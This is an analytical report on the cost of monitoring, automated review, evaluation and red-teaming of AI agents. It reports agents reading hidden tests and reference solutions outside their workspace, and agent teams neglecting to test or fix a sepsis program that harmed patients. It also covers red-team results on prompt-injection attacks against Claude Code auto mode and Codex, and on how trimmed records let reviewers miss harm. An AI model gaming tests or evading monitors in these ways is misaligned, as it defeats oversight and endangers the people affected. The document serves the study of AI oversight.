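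The same team tuned the reviewer to miss some problems on purpose, because programmers ignore a tool that complains too much. It wants a comment to appear only when the expected saving is greater than the expected cost:

*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a review comment has an 80% chance of being right, takes a programmer five minutes to check ($7.50), and wastes another $15 if it is wrong. If a correct comment would save $60 of later repairs, the expected benefit is 48 − 7.50 − 3, or $37.50. If it would only fix a spelling mistake worth $2, the firm loses about $9 on average, even though the comment is probably correct.

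OpenAI's automated reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling over 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. At 15 minutes each, people would need over 25,000 hours a day to review them, so without the automated reviewer many of these changes would probably have received a quick glance or no review. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, though, and may share blind spots. OpenAI says there is no clean way to measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer finds useful problems in human and AI code.

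### Who pays for the reviews?

Nobody has published how much automated review adds to an agent's bill or running time. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned of a possible "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency" but gave no numbers. OpenAI tracks the delay its reviewer adds but hasn't released the figures. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) estimates that a Codex review costs 10 to 30% as much as using a leading model for the main work, but labels this a guess based on what small models generally cost.

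Vaughan's range still gives a rough idea of scale. If 7.2% of actions need a review and each review costs 0.1 to 0.3 times as much as an ordinary step, automated review would add between 0.7% and 2.2% to the computing bill. Even if each review cost as much as a full step, the increase would be 7.2%. An agent that works mostly through unsandboxed shell commands would need far more reviews, and the increase could be several times higher.

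The delay is probably modest too. At an assumed three seconds per review, OpenAI's 720 reviews would add 36 minutes across 10,000 actions. Cursor runs its reviewer over the same connection as the main agent, which avoids an extra trip to the server before each reviewed action. Gomes and McPeak found that models set to reason less weren't always faster. When such a model had trouble interpreting an action, it could use more time and tokens and still give a worse answer, so choosing a lower reasoning setting may not reduce the cost of review.

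In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex customer asks why the reviewer shows far more turns than the models their firm had chosen. The dashboard listed 12,092 turns for the month across all models, and the reviewer took up much of the chart. The customer also asks whether the reviewer's turns count against paid usage.

A high number of turns doesn't necessarily mean a high cost. Each review counts as a turn, while one turn by the main agent can include many actions. If a Codex turn contained ten actions, about the average for a Claude Code prompt, 10,000 actions would take 1,000 turns, and the 720 reviews would add another 720. Most of those reviews would be short, so a dashboard that showed tokens or money would be more useful than one that counted turns.

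OpenAI now doesn't charge most customers when a model reviews an agent's actions. *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* states that these checks are free and don't count towards usage limits for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. That statement doesn't mention firms that connect through OpenAI's API and pay by the token.

Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team plans for the reviews in August 2026. On 19 September, according to its changelog, it also stopped charging Enterprise and API customers, including those who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and moved their reviews onto its servers by default. Some sessions can still fall back to the older, billed reviews, for example when a company's network gateway strips out the server's results. Claude Code warns users when this happens.

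Four days later, Anthropic extended the server's reviews to shell commands that only read data or that run inside a sandbox. An Enterprise customer's charge for reviews could therefore have fallen to zero in the same week that the number of reviews went up. The customer still has to wait for the reviews, and Anthropic has to recover the cost of the computing somewhere in its prices. The reviews are also harder for a firm to count, because Claude Code's debug log lists the requests that Claude Code sends and has no separate entries for checks done by the server.

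Since 28 September, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode by default on every plan, including business plans. Administrators can switch it off or choose another default. In Anthropic's other Claude apps, auto mode began rolling out to individual and Team plans in late October, and Enterprise administrators will get an email before it reaches them. Organisations set up for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode. Scripted runs with no person present also start in manual mode, according to Anthropic's current documentation. In those runs, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the firm has allowed it in advance or turned on auto mode.

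## How much do firms put into testing and red-teaming?

Testing an agent thoroughly probably costs several times as much as recording what it does, because people have to write the test cases, judge the answers and attack the system. Many firms do little testing. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey from late 2025, nearly a quarter of respondents with live agents ran no evaluations at all. In other surveys, the share of firms that red-team their AI systems ranges from a fifth to a half. No firm has published a testing budget alongside the permissions it gives its agents, so any link between the two has to be inferred from prices, surveys and a few well-documented tests.

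### What a firm buys and when it pays

An offline test set might hold 200 past refund requests with the right decision for each. Writing it is mostly a one-off cost, but each run adds a computing cost. A firm might run it once per release, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes including such tests in the automatic checks on each code change, so a team that ships changes daily could pay for a full run every day.

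The same service can score a sample of live runs. If a firm scores a fixed percentage of runs, whether with the service or with human graders, the cost rises with traffic. A fixed number of runs is enough to measure average quality, but it will miss most individual errors, such as customers getting the wrong refund. If 2% of runs go wrong, grading 500 runs chosen at random gives that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, whether the agents completed 100,000 runs that month or ten million.

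Outside testers charge a day rate for red-teaming exercises of a set length, so the price doesn't depend on traffic. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, so the bill depends on how many they find.

### How many firms run evaluations

LangChain received 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. About 57% of respondents had agents in production.

| | All respondents | With agents in production |
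|---|---|---|
| Some observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluations | 52.4% | Not given |
| Online evaluations | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluations | 29.5% | 22.8% |

At least 49% of the respondents with live agents therefore had observability but no online evaluations. A team can often turn on tracing in a day, but it can't score anything until someone decides what a correct answer looks like. Computing cost may not be the main obstacle, since respondents cited cost as a barrier to production less often than in earlier years, while about a third cited quality.

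Among firms that evaluated their agents, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% had a model do the scoring. Pan and colleagues found a similar mix among teams with agents in production.

The sample leans heavily towards technology companies, which supplied 63% of the responses, and towards small organisations. Those with fewer than 100 people supplied 49%, and those with 10,000 or more only 9%. LangChain also sells evaluation tools and ran the survey publicly, so 52.4% is probably too high for firms in general. In that figure, a team with a dozen test questions counts the same as one with thousands.

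### What a test run costs

The best public prices for testing agents come from academic benchmarks. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark. The median cost of one pass was $22 for 50 airline customer-service tasks and $163 for 50 software repairs. A single repair cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. The medians for the seven benchmarks Ndzomga priced add up to about $790.

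A single pass is cheap by a large firm's standards, but it isn't very informative. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It cites an agent whose success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, the second figure would be below 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. A firm deciding which requests can go ahead without approval needs to know which tasks the agent handles reliably, and it can only find out by paying for repeated runs.

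Grading an agent's work can cost more than producing it. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers, one attempt at a paper cost about $400 in model fees. Grading it with a small model cost $66, while a stronger model would have cost about $830.

Staff time is also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before they built shared software for it. At $90 an hour, that is $3,600, or 22 times the median cost of a pass over the software repairs. Some spending also goes on faulty tests. The team discarded one airline agent's results because of leaked test data, which it discovered only after paying for the runs. An agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the original airline tasks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found further measurement errors in the leaderboard, which its maintainers confirmed.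 It notes that a cost counter can count a call twice and still give a plausible total, so these dollar figures are best read as approximate.

Ndzomga shortened the tests by keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and mostly preserved the ranking of agents, since a task that almost all agents pass, or almost all fail, does little to separate better agents from worse ones. But the shorter tests were much less reliable for predicting an agent's actual score. They are adequate for choosing between two agents but a poor basis for removing an approval gate, because the firm then needs to know how often the agent fails, including on easy requests.

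Longer runs make each test more expensive. For 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task with the time it would take a person. Tasks that take people longer tended to need more tokens, though the number varied a lot. A firm that moves from ten-minute jobs to ten-hour jobs should therefore expect to pay more per test.

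### What red-teamers charge

Consultancies that sell to the British public sector publish day rates. *Services Rate Card* (2026), from a supplier on the government's G-Cloud marketplace, lists ordinary penetration testing, which looks for ways to break into a system, at £1,200 a day and AI penetration testing at £1,600, a third more. *AI Red Teaming*, from the security firm Razorthorn, lists £950 to £1,250 per "unit" a day. Faculty, an AI company, charges £700 to £3,000 for a broader safety service that includes red-teaming. If a unit is one person, ten days of one tester's time would cost between £7,000 and £30,000. The listings don't give the number of days a typical agent needs, which matters at least as much as the rate.

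The hypothetical firm from the section on recording had 100,000 runs a month at 50 cents each, so its monthly model bill was $50,000. A moderately thorough testing programme for it might look like this, with graders at $90 an hour, testers at £1,600 a day and an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Testing | Assumed amount | Monthly cost | Share of model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test set | 200 tasks, 8 repeats, 2 releases a month | $1,600 | 3.2% |
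| Model scoring of live runs | 5% of runs at 4 cents each | $200 | 0.4% |
| Human grading | 500 runs at 5 minutes each | $3,750 | 7.5% |
| Outside red team | 2 testers for 2 weeks a year | $3,470 | 6.9% |

The total is about $9,000 a month, or 18% of the model bill. Recording every run on LangSmith would cost $645. Human graders and outside testers account for four-fifths of the testing cost. The table leaves out the work of writing the test set. If that took an engineer a month, it would add a one-time cost of about $14,400, plus the cost of keeping the answers up to date.

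### How many firms red-team, and how often

NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) surveyed 164 security and data leaders in August and September 2025. Of their organisations, 19% had red-teaming in place and 42% had monitoring. But 46% hadn't started using agents, so they had no agents to test. If all the red-teaming was at the other organisations, about 35% of those did it. The report's summary puts the share implementing or scaling agents at 72%, which doesn't match the detailed results, where 14% had agents in production or across several departments and 40% were running pilots.

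Penetration tests at large American companies increasingly cover AI. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) surveyed 300 companies with at least 3,000 employees in December 2025 and found that 52% included AI systems in their adversarial testing. In a separate question, only 4% said they had added no AI-related scenarios, but the options included AI-generated phishing, which mostly tests whether employees fall for a fake message, so the 52% is the more useful figure.

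Cobalt's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* gives a lower number, with about one-third of 150 security leaders saying their organisations regularly assessed the security of their AI or language-model deployments. "Regularly" could mean every week or every year. Pentera and Cobalt both ask about AI in general, so a company that had tested one customer-service chatbot but none of its agents could answer yes. All three sponsors sell security products or testing.

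The surveys give even less detail about money. Pentera's respondents spent an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration testing of all kinds, but only 1% had a separate budget for AI security. If testers split their time evenly across the ten areas in the survey, such as cloud systems and employees' laptops, AI would get about $30,000, enough for about 14 days of one tester's time at £1,600 a day. The real split is unknown, and so is spending on bug bounties for agents.

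Budget doesn't seem to be the main barrier for these companies. When Pentera asked for the two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% chose a lack of expertise, 30% chose unclear testing methods and 17% chose a limited budget. Paying for a test also doesn't guarantee that the flaws it finds get fixed. According to Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), organisations resolved only 38% of the vulnerabilities that its testers found in AI systems, the lowest rate of any test type in its data.

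### Two outside tests of auto mode

During a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research gave the company a set of successful synthetic attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never saw.

Anthropic reports that on that separate set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had been shown, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence. If the old version missed 12 of 100 unseen attacks, the new one would miss about six of those and about two of the other 88, or about 8% in total.

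The pilot didn't measure how often auto mode misses harmful actions in ordinary work, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% that way. The announcement also gives no false alarm rates from before and after the changes, so it's unclear whether the reviewer became stricter about harmless actions too. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot as a way to develop its testing methods, and mentions overblocking as one of the problems developers have to weigh. Apollo sells its own monitoring product. Neither company reports what the pilot cost.

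Two testers for two weeks would cost about $41,600 at the rates above. Suppose one reviewed action in 1,000 is harmful and the five-point improvement carries over to real work. A firm with a million reviewed actions a year would stop 50 more harmful ones, so the test would pay for itself in a year if each would have cost the firm at least $832. A firm with 10,000 reviewed actions a year would stop only one more every two years, and that action would have to cost at least $83,200 for the test to pay for itself over one year's average savings. Because the test is better value when it covers more actions, there is a good reason for the developer of a reviewer to buy it instead of leaving it to each customer.

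Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, didn't share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model and setting. None of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automated review on and 19.03% with full access.

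The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer had far more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded from 137 to 42.

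Even if all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% with no successes observed. But each scenario was repeated ten times, and counting each one only once raises that upper limit to about 4%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who kept adapting to it. The test also didn't cover the safeguards in the two companies' own browser tools, or agents that overstep without any attacker. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

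Computing was probably a small part of the cost. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, 720 attempts would cost about $1,300 for each model and setting. If each scenario took half a day to write, the set would take 36 days and cost £57,600 at the G-Cloud rate. Trajectory Labs could reuse the scenarios on the next model, at least until developers had seen them.

### What decides how much firms test?

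Testing seems to be somewhat more common once agents go live. LangChain's totals imply that about 38% of respondents without agents in production ran no evaluations, compared with 23% of respondents with agents in production. That may be because live agents can do more damage, or because the teams had been working on them for longer.

Offline testing is tied to releases, since a team usually wants to know whether a new version is worse than the last. Apollo expects to run future campaigns when a monitor has a new version or when the models themselves become riskier, for example by making more irreversible mistakes. Anthropic's tests came before it made auto mode the default, so in that case the spending preceded a large increase in autonomy. But Anthropic was also about to launch a product, and few of its customers will have a comparable reason to hire two outside labs.

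Outside requirements also determine when some firms test. In Pentera's survey, 44% of respondents said their cyber insurer required proof of penetration testing of their AI systems. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, describes it as a standard for agents with outside tests every quarter and certification every year. BSI, the British standards body, carries out part of the audit and says the certification combines adversarial testing with a structured audit. Among Cobalt's 450 respondents, 40% did penetration testing mainly for compliance, while 53% treated it as a continuous, risk-driven programme. Those answers cover all software, not only AI systems.

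Customers may be less demanding than insurers. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 86% of organisations in Cobalt's research deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing, even though 75% considered third-party software a top risk. A vendor whose customers don't ask for proof has little commercial reason to pay for a test every quarter.

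No public data show whether firms test more when they give an agent more freedom. Suppose a retailer raises its refund agent's limit from $50 to $5,000. The largest possible loss on a single refund grows a hundredfold, but the code and the model stay the same, so a test that runs only on new releases wouldn't run. The proof of testing that the retailer sent its insurer in January might still satisfy the policy, and the next quarterly test could be almost three months away.

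## Does monitoring cost grow more slowly than autonomy?

Monitoring cost grows more slowly than autonomy in some ways. A firm that runs an agent more often spreads the cost of its policies and test sets over more work. But if a reviewing model rereads the whole record before every action, its cost per action rises as the run gets longer. Human time per action has fallen steeply where automated reviewers took over approvals, but a firm can make that switch only once. No firm seems to have published both its monitoring cost and its agents' autonomy at two different dates, so any estimate of the overall rate has to rely on prices, experiments and models.

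### How to measure the growth

Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be a firm's monitoring cost before and after some change, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ its agents' autonomy. The elasticity of monitoring cost compares how far the two moved:

elasticity = ln(*M*₂ / *M*₁) / ln(*A*₂ / *A*₁)

At an elasticity of 1, monitoring cost rises in proportion to autonomy, and below 1, it rises more slowly. Suppose an agent goes from 10 actions between human check-ins to 100, and the cost of monitoring a run rises from $1 to $5. The elasticity is ln 5 / ln 10, or 0.70, where ln is the natural logarithm, and monitoring each action now costs 5 cents instead of 10. If the cost had risen to $20, the elasticity would be 1.30.

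The formula requires a single number for autonomy, but run length, permissions and reversibility can't be combined into one. Suppose a retailer raises its refund agent's limit from $50 to $5,000 and changes nothing else, including what it spends on monitoring. The elasticity is zero if autonomy is measured by the refund limit, but undefined if it is measured by run length, which hasn't changed. Running ten copies of an agent lets the firm use it more, but doesn't increase how much each copy does before a person steps in.

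A firm that checks a smaller share of actions also appears to save money, but more losses get through. If *N* actions each have a chance *p* of causing a loss *L*, and reviewers catch a share *d* of those losses, the remaining expected loss is *N* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*). Suppose a firm reviews all 10 actions in a run with a catch rate of 83%, then lets runs grow to 100 actions but still reviews 10. Its monitoring cost hasn't changed, so the elasticity is zero, but the remaining expected loss is 54 times as large.

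Even a firm that reviews all 100 actions lets through ten times as much harm as before. To keep total harm constant, it would have to cut its miss rate from 17% to 1.7%, and more review may not achieve that. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested additional review on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With one reviewing model and one round of review, agents solved 62.7% of tasks at $0.47 each. Four rounds raised that to 66.1% at $0.77, so spending rose 64% and failures fell by about 9%. Review accounted for about $0.14 of the $0.77, and the agent's own work, including its revisions, accounted for the rest. Those reviewers were looking for wrong answers, and harmful actions may be easier or harder to catch. The calculations below hold risk per action constant, which is a more lenient standard than holding total harm constant.

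A model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts review and harm into one sum. If a share *a* of actions goes unreviewed, a review costs *c*, and an unreviewed action causes expected harm *h*, the cost per action is:

(1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + *βa*)

The *β* term makes harm grow faster as more actions go unreviewed, because uncaught errors compound. With *β* at 1.5, the cheapest choice for a low-stakes agent is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. That figure matches a ratio of harm to review cost of 0.3, but the text gives the ratio as a third, which would yield 67%. At a ratio of 0.8, the best share to leave unreviewed is 8%, and once harm exceeds the cost of a review, it is zero.

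For the low-stakes agent, review spending falls by 78% compared with reviewing everything, but total cost falls by only 27% because the expected harm from unreviewed errors offsets most of the saving. A firm looking only at its monitoring budget would overestimate the saving nearly threefold. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes a review catches every error.

### Fixed costs spread over more runs

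The agents at the hypothetical firm from earlier sections complete 100,000 runs and take a million actions a month. The firm's offline tests, outside red team and grading of 500 runs cost $8,820 a month no matter how much the agents do. Suppose the firm also pays a person 75 cents to approve each irreversible action, and that these make up 0.8% of all actions.

| Runs a month | Testing and grading | Traces and model scoring | Human approvals | Total | Elasticity from the row above |
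|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $8,820 | $845 | $6,000 | $15,665 | |
| 1 million | $8,820 | $7,145 | $60,000 | $75,965 | 0.69 |
| 10 million | $8,820 | $70,145 | $600,000 | $678,965 | 0.95 |

Over the first tenfold increase, monitoring cost appears to grow clearly more slowly than autonomy. By the second, fixed costs are too small a share of the total to matter, so the total grows almost in proportion. Without the human approvals, the elasticities for the two increases would be 0.22 and 0.69. Low elasticities therefore occur mostly in small firms, or in firms that have just paid for their first test set.

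The discussion so far covers only heavier use of an agent with the same permissions. New permissions bring new fixed costs, since a firm can't use a test set of 200 refund decisions to check whether the agent can safely sign contracts. A firm that adds one type of task at a time may pay for a policy, a sandbox change and a set of test cases each time, so its monitoring cost would rise roughly in proportion to the range of permissions.

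### Will people's time keep falling?

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the oversight cost of one case. Every decision costs the automatic rate, and each decision that goes to a person adds the difference between the human and automatic rates. At 4 cents for an automatic decision and 75 cents for a human one, a case with 100 decisions, 5 of them human, costs $7.55. A case ten times as long costs ten times as much if people still make 5% of the decisions. Cost grows more slowly than case length only if the human share falls as cases get longer. OpenAI's snapshot, with three human stops in 10,000 actions, shows that the share can be tiny, but it covers only one level of autonomy.

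The share could fall because one approved plan or standing rule can cover many similar actions, but each human check may take longer. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the cost of checking an agent's output depends on the depth of its reasoning as well as its length, because a reviewer who skips a level can miss an error that later steps build on. Twenty separate spelling corrections take about twenty times as long to check as one. A twenty-step financial calculation could take much more than twenty times as long to check as a single step, because the reviewer has to work out how each result depends on the earlier ones.

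*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling while computing and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the task equals an expert's wage, times the wait until the outcome becomes clear, divided by the expert's experience. That wait can be milliseconds for a compiler error or years for a bad venture capital investment. As agents take on slower and more uncertain work, the model predicts a growing set of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and firms find it profitable to deploy agents on them anyway. Measured spending on verification could then grow slowly because firms leave more work unverified.

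The result depends partly on how Catalini and colleagues define "verification", though. They count any check that a machine can do, such as a unit test, as execution, so automation can never make verification cheaper. A firm's accounts would include both the checks a machine can do and those it can't. The paper also doesn't estimate any of its cost curves from data.

Monitoring cost can also seem to grow more slowly than autonomy because reviewers' hours are limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't expand just because agents produce more code. If five reviewers face twice as many changes, their salaries stay the same and each change gets half the attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. Individual employees can produce the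 same effect. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who weighs success against effort when deciding how much to delegate and how carefully to check, and finds that work quality can fall even when the worker chooses rationally.

A firm needs to know how many agents one person can oversee at an acceptable error rate, a number that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) compares to a manager's span of control. The number depends on the task and on how much the firm values reliability. If one engineer can safely oversee eight agents, the firm pays one more engineer's salary for every eight agents it adds, so monitoring cost rises in steps, in proportion to the number of agents.

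### What the reviewer has to read

When a reviewing model rereads the whole record before every action, the tokens it reads add up quickly, as they do in a trace that stores every call's full input. If each action adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens over *n* actions. The table compares that total with the tokens read under two cheaper kinds of review.

| What the reviewer reads | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | Elasticity, 10 to 100 | Elasticity, 100 to 1,000 |
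|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, before each action | 55,000 | 5.05 million | 500.5 million | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| The last ten actions, before each action | 55,000 | 955,000 | 9.96 million | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| Everything, once at the end | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Caching makes the rereading much cheaper. At $2 per million new tokens and 20 cents per million cached ones, reading everything before each action costs about 3 cents for 10 actions and $1.19 for 100, compared with 11 cents and $10.10 without a cache. The elasticity over that range falls to 1.61. It rises again to 1.93 between 100 and 1,000 actions, because by then nearly everything the reviewer reads is cached.

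Those sums leave out the charge for caching text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that Anthropic bills this separately, at a rate that depends on how long the cached text lasts, and uses the five-minute rate in its calculations. If an agent calls its reviewer only every twenty minutes, a five-minute cache would expire between calls and the firm would pay full price for the whole record.

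The agent's own bill grows for the same reason, since each model call resends the conversation so far. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) recalculated the cost of 600 public coding-agent runs with caching included. Cost rose in proportion to the number of turns raised to the power 1.23, so ten times the turns would cost about 17 times as much. The tenth of runs with the most turns (median 168) cost seven times as much as the tenth with the fewest (median 36).

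That exponent is well below 2, mainly because 98.6% of the input came from the cache at an assumed tenth of the normal price. The longest runs also had smaller tool results. Some relationship between cost and the number of turns is automatic, because cost is a sum over turns. The data set also excluded agents that hit their turn limit, and real caches work less well than this one. Ignoring the cache discount would overstate the cost by a factor of 7.1 if caching were nearly perfect, but only 2.4 if it were 75% effective. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that the share of text that comes from the cache varies widely between kinds of agent.

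Stating monitoring overhead as a percentage of the model bill can hide a rise in the cost of reviewing each action. If the reviewer's bill grows at the same rate as the agent's, its share of the total stays constant. A firm that spends 10% of its model bill on review for both short and long runs could therefore conclude that monitoring cost had grown only as fast as autonomy. But review would cost more per action in the longer runs, and the elasticity of review cost would be 1.23 measured against actions and 1 measured against the agent's bill.

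Trimming the record slows the growth in token use. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares resending a whole conversation with sending at most 4,000 tokens per turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, resending everything uses about 6 times as many tokens over 100 turns and 13 times as many over 200. Shortening only the tool results helps much less. Even when nearly every result was shortened, Kumar and Pandey estimated savings of 11–19%, because the median result was only 118 to 286 tokens long. Cutting the results short saved as much as paying a cheaper model to summarise them.

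A trimmed record can hide harm that builds up slowly. If an agent copies a customer list in its third action and uploads it in its sixtieth, a reviewer that reads only the last ten actions may take the upload for an ordinary file transfer. Trimming therefore saves less than it appears to, because the reviewer catches less harm. OpenAI has moved its own monitoring towards whole runs. Sending only risky actions to the reviewer keeps the record intact. Reviewing one action in ten cuts the reading by about nine-tenths at any run length, but the total still grows with the square of that length.

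Splitting a job among sub-agents shortens each record. Ten sub-agents with ten actions each would need 550,000 tokens of review instead of 5.05 million. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), agents that divided their work this way used far fewer tokens on a set of crafting tasks, especially the harder ones, but many more on two other sets, where their strategies were longer than the single agent's. A reviewer that follows each sub-agent separately also can't connect what one copies with what another uploads.

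### Teams produce more to record

Agents in teams also send each other messages, which go into the trace. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, a team with a central coordinator 27.7, and a team that combined a coordinator with direct messages 44.3. The paper estimates from the averages for each design that turns grow as 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents. Doubling a team from three agents to six would raise the total from about 24 turns to 69. The formula is only a rough guide, because three-agent teams averaged from 11 to 26 turns depending on their design.

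A later experiment suggests that this growth can stop. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports on 1,902 runs in which Claude agents wrote small programs together. On a task where each agent held part of the specification, messages rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 71.3 with eight, an elasticity of 1.77. Much of the increase came from an early round of introductions. On a longer, sixteen-step task, the count stayed at 47 between eight and sixteen agents, as the larger teams switched from private messages to announcements.

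Requiring agents to coordinate through shared files made messages, file reads and file writes grow nearly in proportion to team size. The rule also cut output tokens by about 42% at eight agents on the message-heavy task, but it raised them by 10% on a task where agents already passed work through files. How fast a team's trace grows therefore depends a good deal on the firm's choices.

Trace storage is cheap enough at list prices that even quadratic growth may not matter much to the budget. The extra records can also be useful. In one of the experiment's settings, file reads rose from about 3 per run to 39 at eight agents. Most of these reads were outside the team's workspace, where agents opened the reference solution, the hidden tests and other runs' files. The teams passed every test in that setting, so a firm that kept only the results would have missed this behavior.

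### Why agents in teams check less

A single agent often tests its own work and fixes the problems it finds, so the firm gets that check without paying for a separate control. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this checking can disappear when several agents share the job. An earlier paper, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that teams did better on business goals but worse on ethical ones.

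In the main experiment, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

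Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often. Programmers who noticed a problem sometimes left it alone because it was outside their part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

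| Set-up | Gain over the ordinary team, in points | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The 84% figure is tentative. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. The researchers also didn't assign the three behaviours at random. In a second experiment, on a news recommender, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

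A firm that replaces one agent with a team may therefore have to spend more on other controls to keep its risk constant. The choice of control also matters. Having another agent review every part of the program adds a review for each new part, and it didn't reliably close the gap. The safety lead was one of the eight existing programmers, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. If one lead could cover sixteen programmers as effectively as eight, the cost of this control would grow more slowly than the team. The experiment kept the team at nine agents, so it didn't test this, and it used only Claude models.

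### One-time savings and movement along a curve

A curve can show how monitoring cost changes with autonomy at a fixed level of risk. Better technology moves the whole curve down, while giving the agent more freedom moves the firm along it. Elasticity should describe the movement along the curve, but a before-and-after comparison usually mixes the two.

A hypothetical firm's agents perform 10,000 actions a month, of which 720 need approval. At 75 cents each, human approvals cost $540. The firm switches to a model that costs 4 cents a review and passes three of the 720 cases to a person, which cuts the monthly cost to about $31. Over the same year, its agents' work grows to 100,000 actions a month, which raises the cost to about $310. Monitoring now costs 43% less than at the start, although the number of actions has risen tenfold, so the elasticity of monitoring cost with respect to actions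 is −0.24. But the saving came from replacing human approvals, and few are left to replace. With the model in place, monitoring cost grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Better tools can also save people's time while keeping them involved. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, though their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. This is another downward shift in the monitoring cost curve, but the added confidence might lead people to check less than they should.

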